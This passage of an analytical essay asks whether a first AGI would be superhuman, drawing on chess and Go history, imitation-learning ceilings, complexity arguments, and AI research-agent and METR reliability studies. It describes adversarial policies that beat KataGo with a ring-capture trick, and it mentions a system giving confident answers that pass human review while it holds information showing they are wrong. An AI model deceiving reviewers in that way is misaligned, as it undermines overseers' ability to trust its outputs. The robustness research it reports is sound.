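These results come from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Larger models have more room for separate skills, and the leading ones have improved at mathematics, writing and coding at the same time. So interference does not rule out a single model with many superhuman skills. But it gives developers a reason to leave chess and protein folding to separate programs, particularly when customers gain little from building those abilities into the model.

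### Does narrow success lead to general intelligence?

Critics have long objected that narrow programs, however good they become, have little to do with general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that, after an early success in AI, more steps of the same kind will lead to human intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

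In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She argued that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, when each might be much narrower than it looked. In her view, the obstacle to general AI is common sense, the broad knowledge of the world that people use without noticing.

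Chollet gave a more precise version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill at a task from the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and defined intelligence as the latter. Developers can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited practice. Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the first is far more intelligent. An engine's rating alone is therefore no measure of how well it would learn something new.

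One reply is that narrow methods have carried over to more tasks than the objection suggests. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a forum post from 2021, points out that once researchers had mastered one board game, they could apply similar techniques to others that depend on searching through possible moves. DeepMind went from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several board games and Atari video games without being given the rules. The point is fair for games, but games have clear rules and scores, so it is weak evidence about common sense. The post agrees that researchers tend to mistake progress on a particular task for more general progress.

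The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, which is called few-shot learning. Given three English words with their French translations, for example, it would translate a fourth without further training.

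This reply is strong because few-shot learning is a form of the ability that Chollet says matters, but it does not fully answer him. GPT-3 had already seen a great deal of French, so the examples may have helped it identify a familiar task without teaching it a new one. There is better evidence that later systems can learn something unfamiliar, including in ARC Prize's games, though they still lose what they learned when the game ends.

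Ngo also argued that if chess and Go proved easier for machines than people expected, mathematics and physics might too. Another commenter objected that board games are finite, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. The Olympiad results partly support Ngo, since in 2021 many people would have thought those problems far beyond a language model. But contest problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages, and choosing a worthwhile research question is a different skill.

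Most of this dispute concerns when AGI will arrive. If Dreyfus and Mitchell are right, progress in chess and other narrow tasks does little to bring AGI closer. But chess engines will still exist when AGI does arrive, and it could call them or learn from them. In the model of uneven skills, a longer wait increases the surplus, because the narrow programs have more time to improve.

The objection does affect the third route. If a method works only for tasks with clear rules and scores, reusing it will make a general system superhuman at those tasks but help little with the rest. AlphaProof can use Lean to check immediately whether a proof is valid, but a system has no comparable program for checking whether it has given a friend good advice.

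### A person with the same tools

A general system can most easily inherit a narrow program's skill by calling the program, but people can call narrow programs too. Someone who copies an engine's moves plays chess as well as the engine, and anyone with a calculator can multiply 317 by 913. If an AGI counts as superhuman because it can use these tools, then a person who can use them on a phone also counts as superhuman.

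The objection succeeds against a simple version of the inheritance premise. If both sides have the tool, any advantage with it must come from using it better. In a single chess game, both sides may use it equally well.

For other tasks, an AI could keep a considerable advantage. Suppose a job requires 10,000 separate calculations, and a person needs ten seconds to enter each one and read the result. The person would need about 28 hours, while software could finish in seconds. But the person could also write a short program to do all the calculations. The AI's advantage is therefore greatest when each calculation depends on a judgement about the last result, because a simple program cannot make that judgement.

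An AI might also be able to use far more tools than a person can. Almost anyone can use a calculator, but few people can state a problem in Lean or set up a protein simulation. An AI that had learned to use all of these would have the combined range of many specialists. This advantage would come from the AI's own general ability, not from the narrow programs, and the failures in writing code show that current models do not yet have that ability reliably.

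Whether to compare the AI with a person working with or without tools depends on the claim being made. Competitions usually test unaided ability. Chess players may not consult engines, and Olympiad contestants may not bring calculators. It is therefore fair to compare Olympiad contestants with a model that also works without tools, as OpenAI said its model did in 2025, but not with one that calls a theorem prover.

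Claims about jobs or power need to compare an AI with people who have their usual tools. An employer considering an AI wants to know whether it does better than an accountant with a spreadsheet. The same holds for a general with a simulation or a scientist with AlphaFold. Being better at mental arithmetic gives the AI no advantage in this comparison, because the spreadsheet already does the arithmetic, but skill at deciding what to calculate could be very valuable.

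A person who could use the AGI itself would often match it by passing on its answers. The equipped comparison should therefore be with a person who has every tool that was available just before the AGI arrived. By that standard, the first AGI would not be superhuman at arithmetic or chess merely because it could call a calculator or a chess engine. It would have to choose, combine or direct such programs better than the best people can.

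## Does AI progress stop at the human level?

Premise 4 is that AI systems keep improving at a skill after they match people at it. As the worked example showed, the first AGI would have no surplus without this premise. The history of individual tasks shows whether machines have stopped at the human level before and, if not, how quickly they passed it.

### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts has estimated when machines reached ordinary human performance, and later top human performance, in several tasks.

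| Task | Ordinary level | Top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 (beginner) | 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 (beginner) | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 (beginner) | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 (beginner) | 2018 (strong professional only) | About 20 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 | 3 years |

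The first complete chess program played like a human beginner, with a rating of about 800, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The best engine's rating passed the best human's in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall. According to a forum post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, programs on personal computers rose from a rating of 1631 in 1984 to above human level in 2005.

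Some of the other dates are less certain. The draughts dates come mostly from conflicting accounts on Wikipedia, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* warns that they are somewhat unreliable. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) uses the year DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, but that win does not show it could beat the best. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

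The human error rates for labeling photographs come from very few people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses the median error rate of five untrained people, 19%, as the ordinary level, and the error rate of the better of two trained annotators, 5.1%, as the top level. The best programs had error rates of 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015.

Progress can also be slow when a program starts near expert level. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye. The first program to do so, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, so it was better than the average ophthalmologist at catching the disease and almost as good at clearing healthy eyes. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance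 range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson estimates that AI took around ten years to cross the human range, although these two programs are 20 years apart.

### After the crossing

Chess engines kept improving after they passed the best human players. The top engine rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, about 47 points a year. Between 1957 and 2006 it rose by an average of 43 points a year. The early ratings are rough, but the figures show no sign of a slowdown at the human level.

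Other tasks leave less room for improvement. Image recognition improved more slowly after 2015, but a program with an error rate of 4.5% can improve by at most another 4.5 percentage points. In draughts, researchers had worked out by 2007 how either side can guarantee a draw from the opening position, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. The best human, world champion Marion Tinsley, was already hard to beat. He drew all six games of his 1994 match against the program Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw. The surplus in such tasks is small because of limits in the tasks themselves, which are unrelated to human ability.

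Whether the first AGI is superhuman at a skill, or only better than typical people, depends partly on how long AI takes to go from the typical human level to the best. Suppose AI reaches the typical level in one skill ten years before it does so in its slowest skill. In chess, an average player has a rating of about 1500. At the historical pace of progress, ten years would bring the first AGI to about 1930, still some 900 points below the best people. Passing them would take a lead of more than 30 years. At the pace of image recognition, AI would pass the best trained person about seven years before the ten years were up.

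AI took a long time to cross the range of human ability in chess and other fields, which surprised people who thought that range was narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense compared with the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, so AI might go from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's very quickly. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017 that this argument had seemed convincing until Katja Grace's data on these fields suggested otherwise. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects a related argument, that AI will cross the human range "in a blink" because all human brains have nearly the same design.

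Grace attributes the range of human ability to harmful mutations that make some brains work less well than others. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Small differences between brains can therefore produce large differences in ability that take engineers decades to cover. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also concludes that the human range is substantial compared with the range of ability below it, but leaves open how far ability could extend above it.

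Readers of Slate Star Codex replied that people compare humans with machines only when both have a chance of winning, so they don't hold contests in tasks like compiling spreadsheets. The table may therefore overrepresent slow crossings, because a task stays interesting for longer when machines take decades to cross the human range. Another reader pointed out that this selection effect does not explain why those crossings took so long, but it does make them a poor guide to how quickly machines cross the human range in general.

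Averages also hide sudden jumps. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that machines took more than 30 years to cross the whole human range, but covered much of the professional range in the last two.

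### Google DeepMind's case against a ceiling

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. One of the plan's basic assumptions is that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person.

Their first evidence is that machines have already surpassed the best people at several tasks. The top chess engine of 2024 had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected score of 98.8% against the highest-rated human player in history. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Other programs surpassed people at Go and shogi, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist can.

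Shah and colleagues then argue that AI is becoming more general, so it should become superhuman at more and more tasks. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a single model from 2024 that ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 American students in a qualifying test for the national mathematics Olympiad. It also scored higher than people with doctorates on graduate-level science questions. They acknowledge that general systems still performed well below experts on many tasks.

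Finally, they looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best people and did not find one. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and accept that such a reason may exist. They add that many superhuman systems work very differently from people, so human limits are less likely to apply to them. More computing power has also reliably produced better AI, and developers can keep adding it.

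However, a commenter on the forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that the computing power needed to go far beyond human ability is often expensive, because the human brain is large even by the standards of current machine learning. That would slow progress in general skills but not stop it.

Some programs already outperform the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures, so human ability is not a universal ceiling. But these programs had goals other than matching human performance, such as winning a game or predicting a structure that scientists had measured. Language models begin by learning to imitate what people write, so the success of these programs does not show that language models will also surpass the best people.

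### Why imitation might have a ceiling

A model that learns by imitation is trained to match human performance. Making it larger would only make the imitation more accurate. If it predicted perfectly what a group of doctors would write, it would reproduce their mistakes along with their knowledge.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose k experts answer questions, each equally likely to answer any given one, and a model learns to match their answers exactly. The probability that the model gives some answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score R is therefore also an average:

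R(model) = (R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)) / k

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert, and it will do worse unless all the experts are equally good.

Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but this raises a similar problem. A judge who cannot tell an excellent legal argument from a good one will give both the same mark, so the training will not make the model more likely to produce the excellent one. Shah and colleagues accept that supervising a system becomes harder as it gets further ahead of its supervisor.

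Training data are a further difficulty. The internet contains many explanations by competent people, fewer by the best experts, and almost no examples of work beyond any human's ability. A model can be trained on everything written about a subject without being given an example of how to do better than the best experts.

Together, these points explain how AI could improve quickly up to the human level and then slow down, but they do not imply that it would stop at exactly the same level in every skill. They apply only to systems that depend on human examples or judgement, and developers have several ways to reduce that dependence.

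### Averaging out people's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues show that even a model trained only by imitation can beat everyone it learned from. It can do this if it chooses the most common answer, rather than giving each answer as often as people did.

Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time, while a model that always picks their most common move finds the best move every time. But if the players instead make the same mistake 60% of the time, the second model will make that mistake every time.

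A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each option with the probability it learned for that option. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely option, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the written record of a game. They were not given the rules, a board or the players' ratings.

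Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated the test at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 exceeded that limit by nearly 500 points. As the proof predicts, the models surpassed their training players only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best players in its training data at any temperature.

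The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. The researchers used Stockfish to assess positions from 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players usually move sensibly but occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

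Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players make less varied choices. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves did vary less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random mistakes. The stronger player understands things that the weaker one does not, and a vote among weaker players will not reveal them.

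The experiment is therefore only a partial answer to the imitation argument. A rating of 1500 is about average for a human player, so none of these models came close to the best human players. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

A model trained by imitation can also combine the knowledge of different experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature model can beat every expert if each one is good at a different part of the subject and guesses elsewhere, because the random guesses cancel out and the right answers remain. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The paper studies them with simulated experts who each know different facts. Skill selection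 would explain how a language model can know more chemistry than any historian and more history than any chemist. It gives the model a wider range than any person has, but does not make it better at chemistry than the best chemist.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning does not need human examples to copy, because training favours whichever of the model's own attempts succeed. If one attempt in a thousand solves a problem that no person has solved, the model can learn from that attempt. However, the model must succeed occasionally to have anything to learn from.

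Self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, also supplies new data. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does and it never runs out of useful practice. The first versions of AlphaGo began by learning from human games. In October 2017, DeepMind announced a version that had learned only from self-play, without human games. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, earlier that year.

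Human judges do not always limit a model to human ability either, because judging is often easier than doing. Many readers can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either one. Their ratings could train a model to write better than they do, until they can no longer tell which of two texts is better. Shah and colleagues hope to raise that limit by having AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. But training may reward answers that only look good, and Shah and colleagues describe a system whose confident answers pass human review even though the system has information showing they are wrong.

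### Skills with and without checkable answers

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check an answer quickly and cheaply. A computer can verify a multiplication, a formal proof or the result of a chess game with certainty. It can also run a program against a set of tests, though a program that passes may still have faults. A drug or a business plan has to be tested in the real world, which may take years. Teaching, legal judgement and personal advice have no agreed test of success, so developers rely on human opinion or on rough substitutes such as whether the customer comes back.

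Results from 2025 and 2026 fit this division fairly well. General models trained with reinforcement learning reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 mathematical Olympiad, and by October 2026 the best could multiply 20-digit numbers without a mistake. The Olympiad result is over a year old, so it is a lower bound on what current models can do in mathematics.

Being able to check answers does not make a model good at a task unless developers also spend computing power on training the skill. Anyone can check a chess move with an engine, yet the general models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested in 2026 were well below grandmaster level. When the team trained its own small system for chess, the system nearly matched the median grandmaster, but its explanations, which no engine can check, still scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison is imperfect because Sol is much larger, but the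 small system became strongest at the part of the task that a program could grade.

Evidence about skills without checkable answers is harder to interpret. In the medical trial that Ethan Mollick described, a language model did better than ordinary primary care doctors, but the trial did not compare it with the best ones. Mollick's test of Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026 found it well behind people at important parts of many tasks. Neither result shows that progress stops at the human level. Experts' limited ability to judge answers could slow a model's training, and could also keep them from noticing if the model began to give better advice than any expert.

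*LLM CHESS* finds a link between reasoning and chess strength, which suggests that training on checkable problems may improve other skills too. If reasoning learned from mathematics and code carries over to law or business strategy, AI could surpass experts in those fields even without a way to check each answer. But chess is a game of exact calculation, so it is weak evidence about fields that depend on taste or understanding people.

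This suggests that the first AGI would far exceed the human level in arithmetic, formal mathematics and much of programming, and that its lead in teaching and advice would be smaller or less certain.

### Does computational complexity impose a limit?

Some critics think that the difficulty of problems themselves limits how far any machine could surpass people. The writers Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold have made arguments of this kind, drawing on computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

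1. Most tasks that require intelligence belong to classes of very hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

According to this argument, even a very capable AI would achieve little more than people do. For example, suppose a salesman wants the shortest route through a set of cities, and each additional city doubles the work of finding it. A computer a million times faster than its rival could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the work by about a million.

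Gwern rejects every step. The hardness results usually concern finding perfect answers in the worst case, but most practical problems don't require perfect answers or worst-case guarantees. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A machine can also use better methods, run on more processors or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines that its owners paint on the floor.

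Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second. A chess engine rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's record has an expected score of about 94% against a player at that record rating. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages can also accumulate, as when an investor earns slightly more than the market every year and reinvests the profits.

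Myhrvold's own examples count against his conclusion. He argued that hard mathematical problems would always leave work for people, but he also cited chess and Go as impressive successes for AI. Both games belong to kinds of problem that complexity theorists class as very hard, and machines play them far better than any person. The machines win without playing perfectly, because they only need to make fewer or smaller mistakes than their human opponents.

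Gwern's reply is a convincing argument against a cap at the human level. Complexity theory applies to brains as well as computers, and it does not single out the amount of computation a human brain can do as a limit. The reply is less decisive about how far AI could exceed that level. Where a task needs an exact answer and no shortcut exists, the work still grows steeply with the size of the problem. Even with an enormous advantage in computing power, a machine may be able to add only a few more cities to a travelling salesman problem and still solve it.

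## Does being superhuman at many tasks make a system superhuman overall?

Premise 5 is that superiority in many parts adds up to superiority overall. This depends on how the parts combine. Exam marks add up, so a student's high mark in history can offset a low one in physics, but a chain holds only as much as its weakest link can. Sometimes one ability can make up for a weakness in another, as when someone with a poor memory takes careful notes.

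### Three ways of combining skills

Suppose a machine has three skills. It is 16 times as good as a human at calculation, 4 times as good at recall and half as good at judgement. Suppose also that all people are equally good at each skill, so it does not matter which person we compare it with.

The average of the three is 6.8, far above the human level. The best-known measure of intelligence that works by averaging comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote their 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, it is

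intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. An agent that fails completely in one environment loses only that environment's share of the total, and success elsewhere can outweigh the loss.

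In an uncapped average, one very large score can also outweigh a serious weakness. In the example, judgement would need about 95% of the weight before the machine's score fell to the human level. With a cap on each skill, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, superhuman strengths can't make up for a weakness. If no skill can count for more than 1, the machine's average is 0.83, which is below the human level.

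Scoring by the weakest link gives 0.5. This suits tasks in which every part has to go right, such as surgery, where perfect knowledge of anatomy doesn't make up for unsteady hands.

The machine can use calculation in place of judgement, but calculation is less effective, by an amount that depends on the task. If it is one-eighth as effective, the machine's 16 in calculation is equivalent to 2 in judgement, which is better than its own judgement of 0.5. Every part of the task is then at 2 or above. If calculation is only 1/64 as effective, the 16 is equivalent to 0.25, so the machine does better using its own judgement and stays at 0.5.

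| Method | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8 | Superhuman |
| Average, each skill capped at 1 | 0.83 | Subhuman |
| Weakest link | 0.5 | Subhuman |
| Substitution, calculation one-eighth as effective | 2 | Superhuman |
| Substitution, calculation 1/64 as effective | 0.5 | Subhuman |

The machine is the same in every row, so defending Premise 5 requires showing which method fits the tasks that matter, and this may vary by task.

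### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks the question has no answer. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, by intelligence, but there is no single scale for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but some of its other mental abilities are much weaker than ours.

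Kelly sees machines in the same way. A search engine stores every word on billions of web pages, yet nobody calls it superhuman, because people can do many things it cannot. He expects future systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any single system to do everything better. His evidence is that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

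This combines a claim about meaning with a forecast, and the two need separate answers. Intelligence may have many dimensions, but one mind is still ahead of another under any weighting if it is at least as good on all of them and better on some. Such cases are rare among animals that evolved for different ways of life, but AI developers can look for abilities in which their systems are worse than people and work on improving them.

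In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell gave two replies to Kelly. One is that a machine could exceed people in all relevant dimensions of intelligence, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's strict standard. This answers the claim about meaning, but not the forecast that no such machine will exist.

Russell's other reply applies even if a machine does not outperform people at every task. He writes that chimpanzees "probably" have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow them to. The reply does not depend on whether Russell is right about chimpanzees' memory, because the same argument can be made with Kelly's own example of squirrels.

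In his interview with Ford, Russell concluded that people and AGI can be meaningfully compared even if the machine is stunted in some dimensions. He said that how well the machine can operate in our world is what matters in the long run. This is a better test than counting skills, but it does not support premise 5, because people's decisive abilities could equally outweigh a machine's lead at many tasks. People also dominate apes as a species, using language, tools and knowledge from earlier generations. One unarmed person facing a gorilla has no such advantage, so the comparison with apes is little evidence about a contest between one person and one machine.

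### How chess programs made up for poor judgement

Chess shows how a strength can make up for a weakness. Russell told Ford that Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov demonstrated algorithms that researchers had designed about 30 years earlier and then run on increasingly powerful hardware. One of these algorithms, alpha-beta, reduces the number of positions a program has to examine.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, gives about 1.5 million possible sequences. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines wins a rook for the opponent with no compensation, the program can ignore the other 34 replies, because the new move is already worse than the old one. In the best case, when the program always tries the strongest moves first, it has to evaluate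 only 2,449 final positions.

This let programs look much further ahead in the same time. The first programs to beat grandmasters probably judged individual positions less well than their opponents, but made up for it by examining many more of them.

Search can replace judgement in chess because the program knows the rules and can see the whole board. Russell pointed out that AlphaZero, despite its strength, could not play poker or drive a car, because both require estimates of things the system cannot see. Search is even harder to apply to choosing a research question, because there is no list of legal moves and no rule that decides who has won.

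### The hidden weakness in KataGo

A system that is far better than people at a task on average can still have a weakness that people do not share. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

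Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary, which found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

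The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. But a strong human player on the team learned its method by studying its games. Using it without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to KataGo's training. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 steps of search.

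In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the network's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

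| Defence | Games won by a new ring attack, at 65,536 steps of search |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced, and they made new attacks harder to find. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 steps of search, but only 4% at 4,096. But no defence made KataGo as robust as a person. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against ring attacks.

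The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo. Nobody can train an opponent for thousands of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and a champion who lost to the same trick twice would change tactics. But the results do show that a weak spot matters when an opponent knows about it and can aim for it in every game. Ordinary opponents rarely steer KataGo towards its weak spot, so its average strength decides most of those games.

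They also show how hard it is to verify that a system has no skill below the human level. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the enthusiasts and professionals who used KataGo for years after it appeared in 2019 never exploited these flaws. Anyone going by match results would have marked Go as a superhuman skill. A system could pass every test on an all-skills list and still have a weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

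### Amdahl's law

A weakness can also limit a system without making it fail. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a part takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 days, with 80 for programming and experiments and 20 for choosing the question and interpreting the results. An AI system speeds up the programming and experiments but is no faster than a person at the rest.

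| Speed at programming and experiments | Days for the project | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 100 times human | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times human | 20.08 | 4.98 times |

The overall speedup can never reach five times, because the other 20 days remain. Going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed saves less than a day. So a system's advantage in its best skills may be a very poor guide to how much more it achieves than a person.

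Some bottlenecks, such as the time an experiment takes, are not skills. Kelly, on The Technium, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the answer requires experiments that take time. If the remaining 20 days were spent waiting for cells to grow, even a system superhuman at every cognitive skill would finish the project at most five times faster.

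### Engineering without research judgement

Amdahl's law assumes that every part of the work eventually gets done well, but that did not happen in a test of AI agents as researchers. The test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has changed from what a model was prepared for.

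For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments. Human helpers had to fix one fault in the agents' software, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

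Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had sensible first ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed.

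The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not rethink the experiments. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

This counts against premise 5 because the agents could generate plausible ideas, run experiments and obtain accurate criticism, but did not combine these abilities into good research. Deciding which criticism matters and when to start again is a separate skill, and the agents' other abilities did not make up for the lack of it.

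The evidence comes from only two research questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the first software was probably not the main cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. Few people could write a paper that NeurIPS would accept, so the results place the agents below expert researchers but don't show that they are below typical adults.

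### Reliability over long tasks

Small weaknesses matter more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task only 36% of the time.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how reliability falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Newer models manage far longer tasks, but the example shows how much the length of task a model can handle depends on the reliability required.

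METR fits a curve in which the odds of success change by a constant factor each time the length of the task doubles. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. Cutting the task to a quarter of its length therefore multiplied the odds by four. With t as the length in minutes, this gives

chance of success = 60 / (60 + t)

If the curve held at the extremes, the model would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 36 seconds. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why a system can look close to a skilled worker by one figure and useless for the same job by another.

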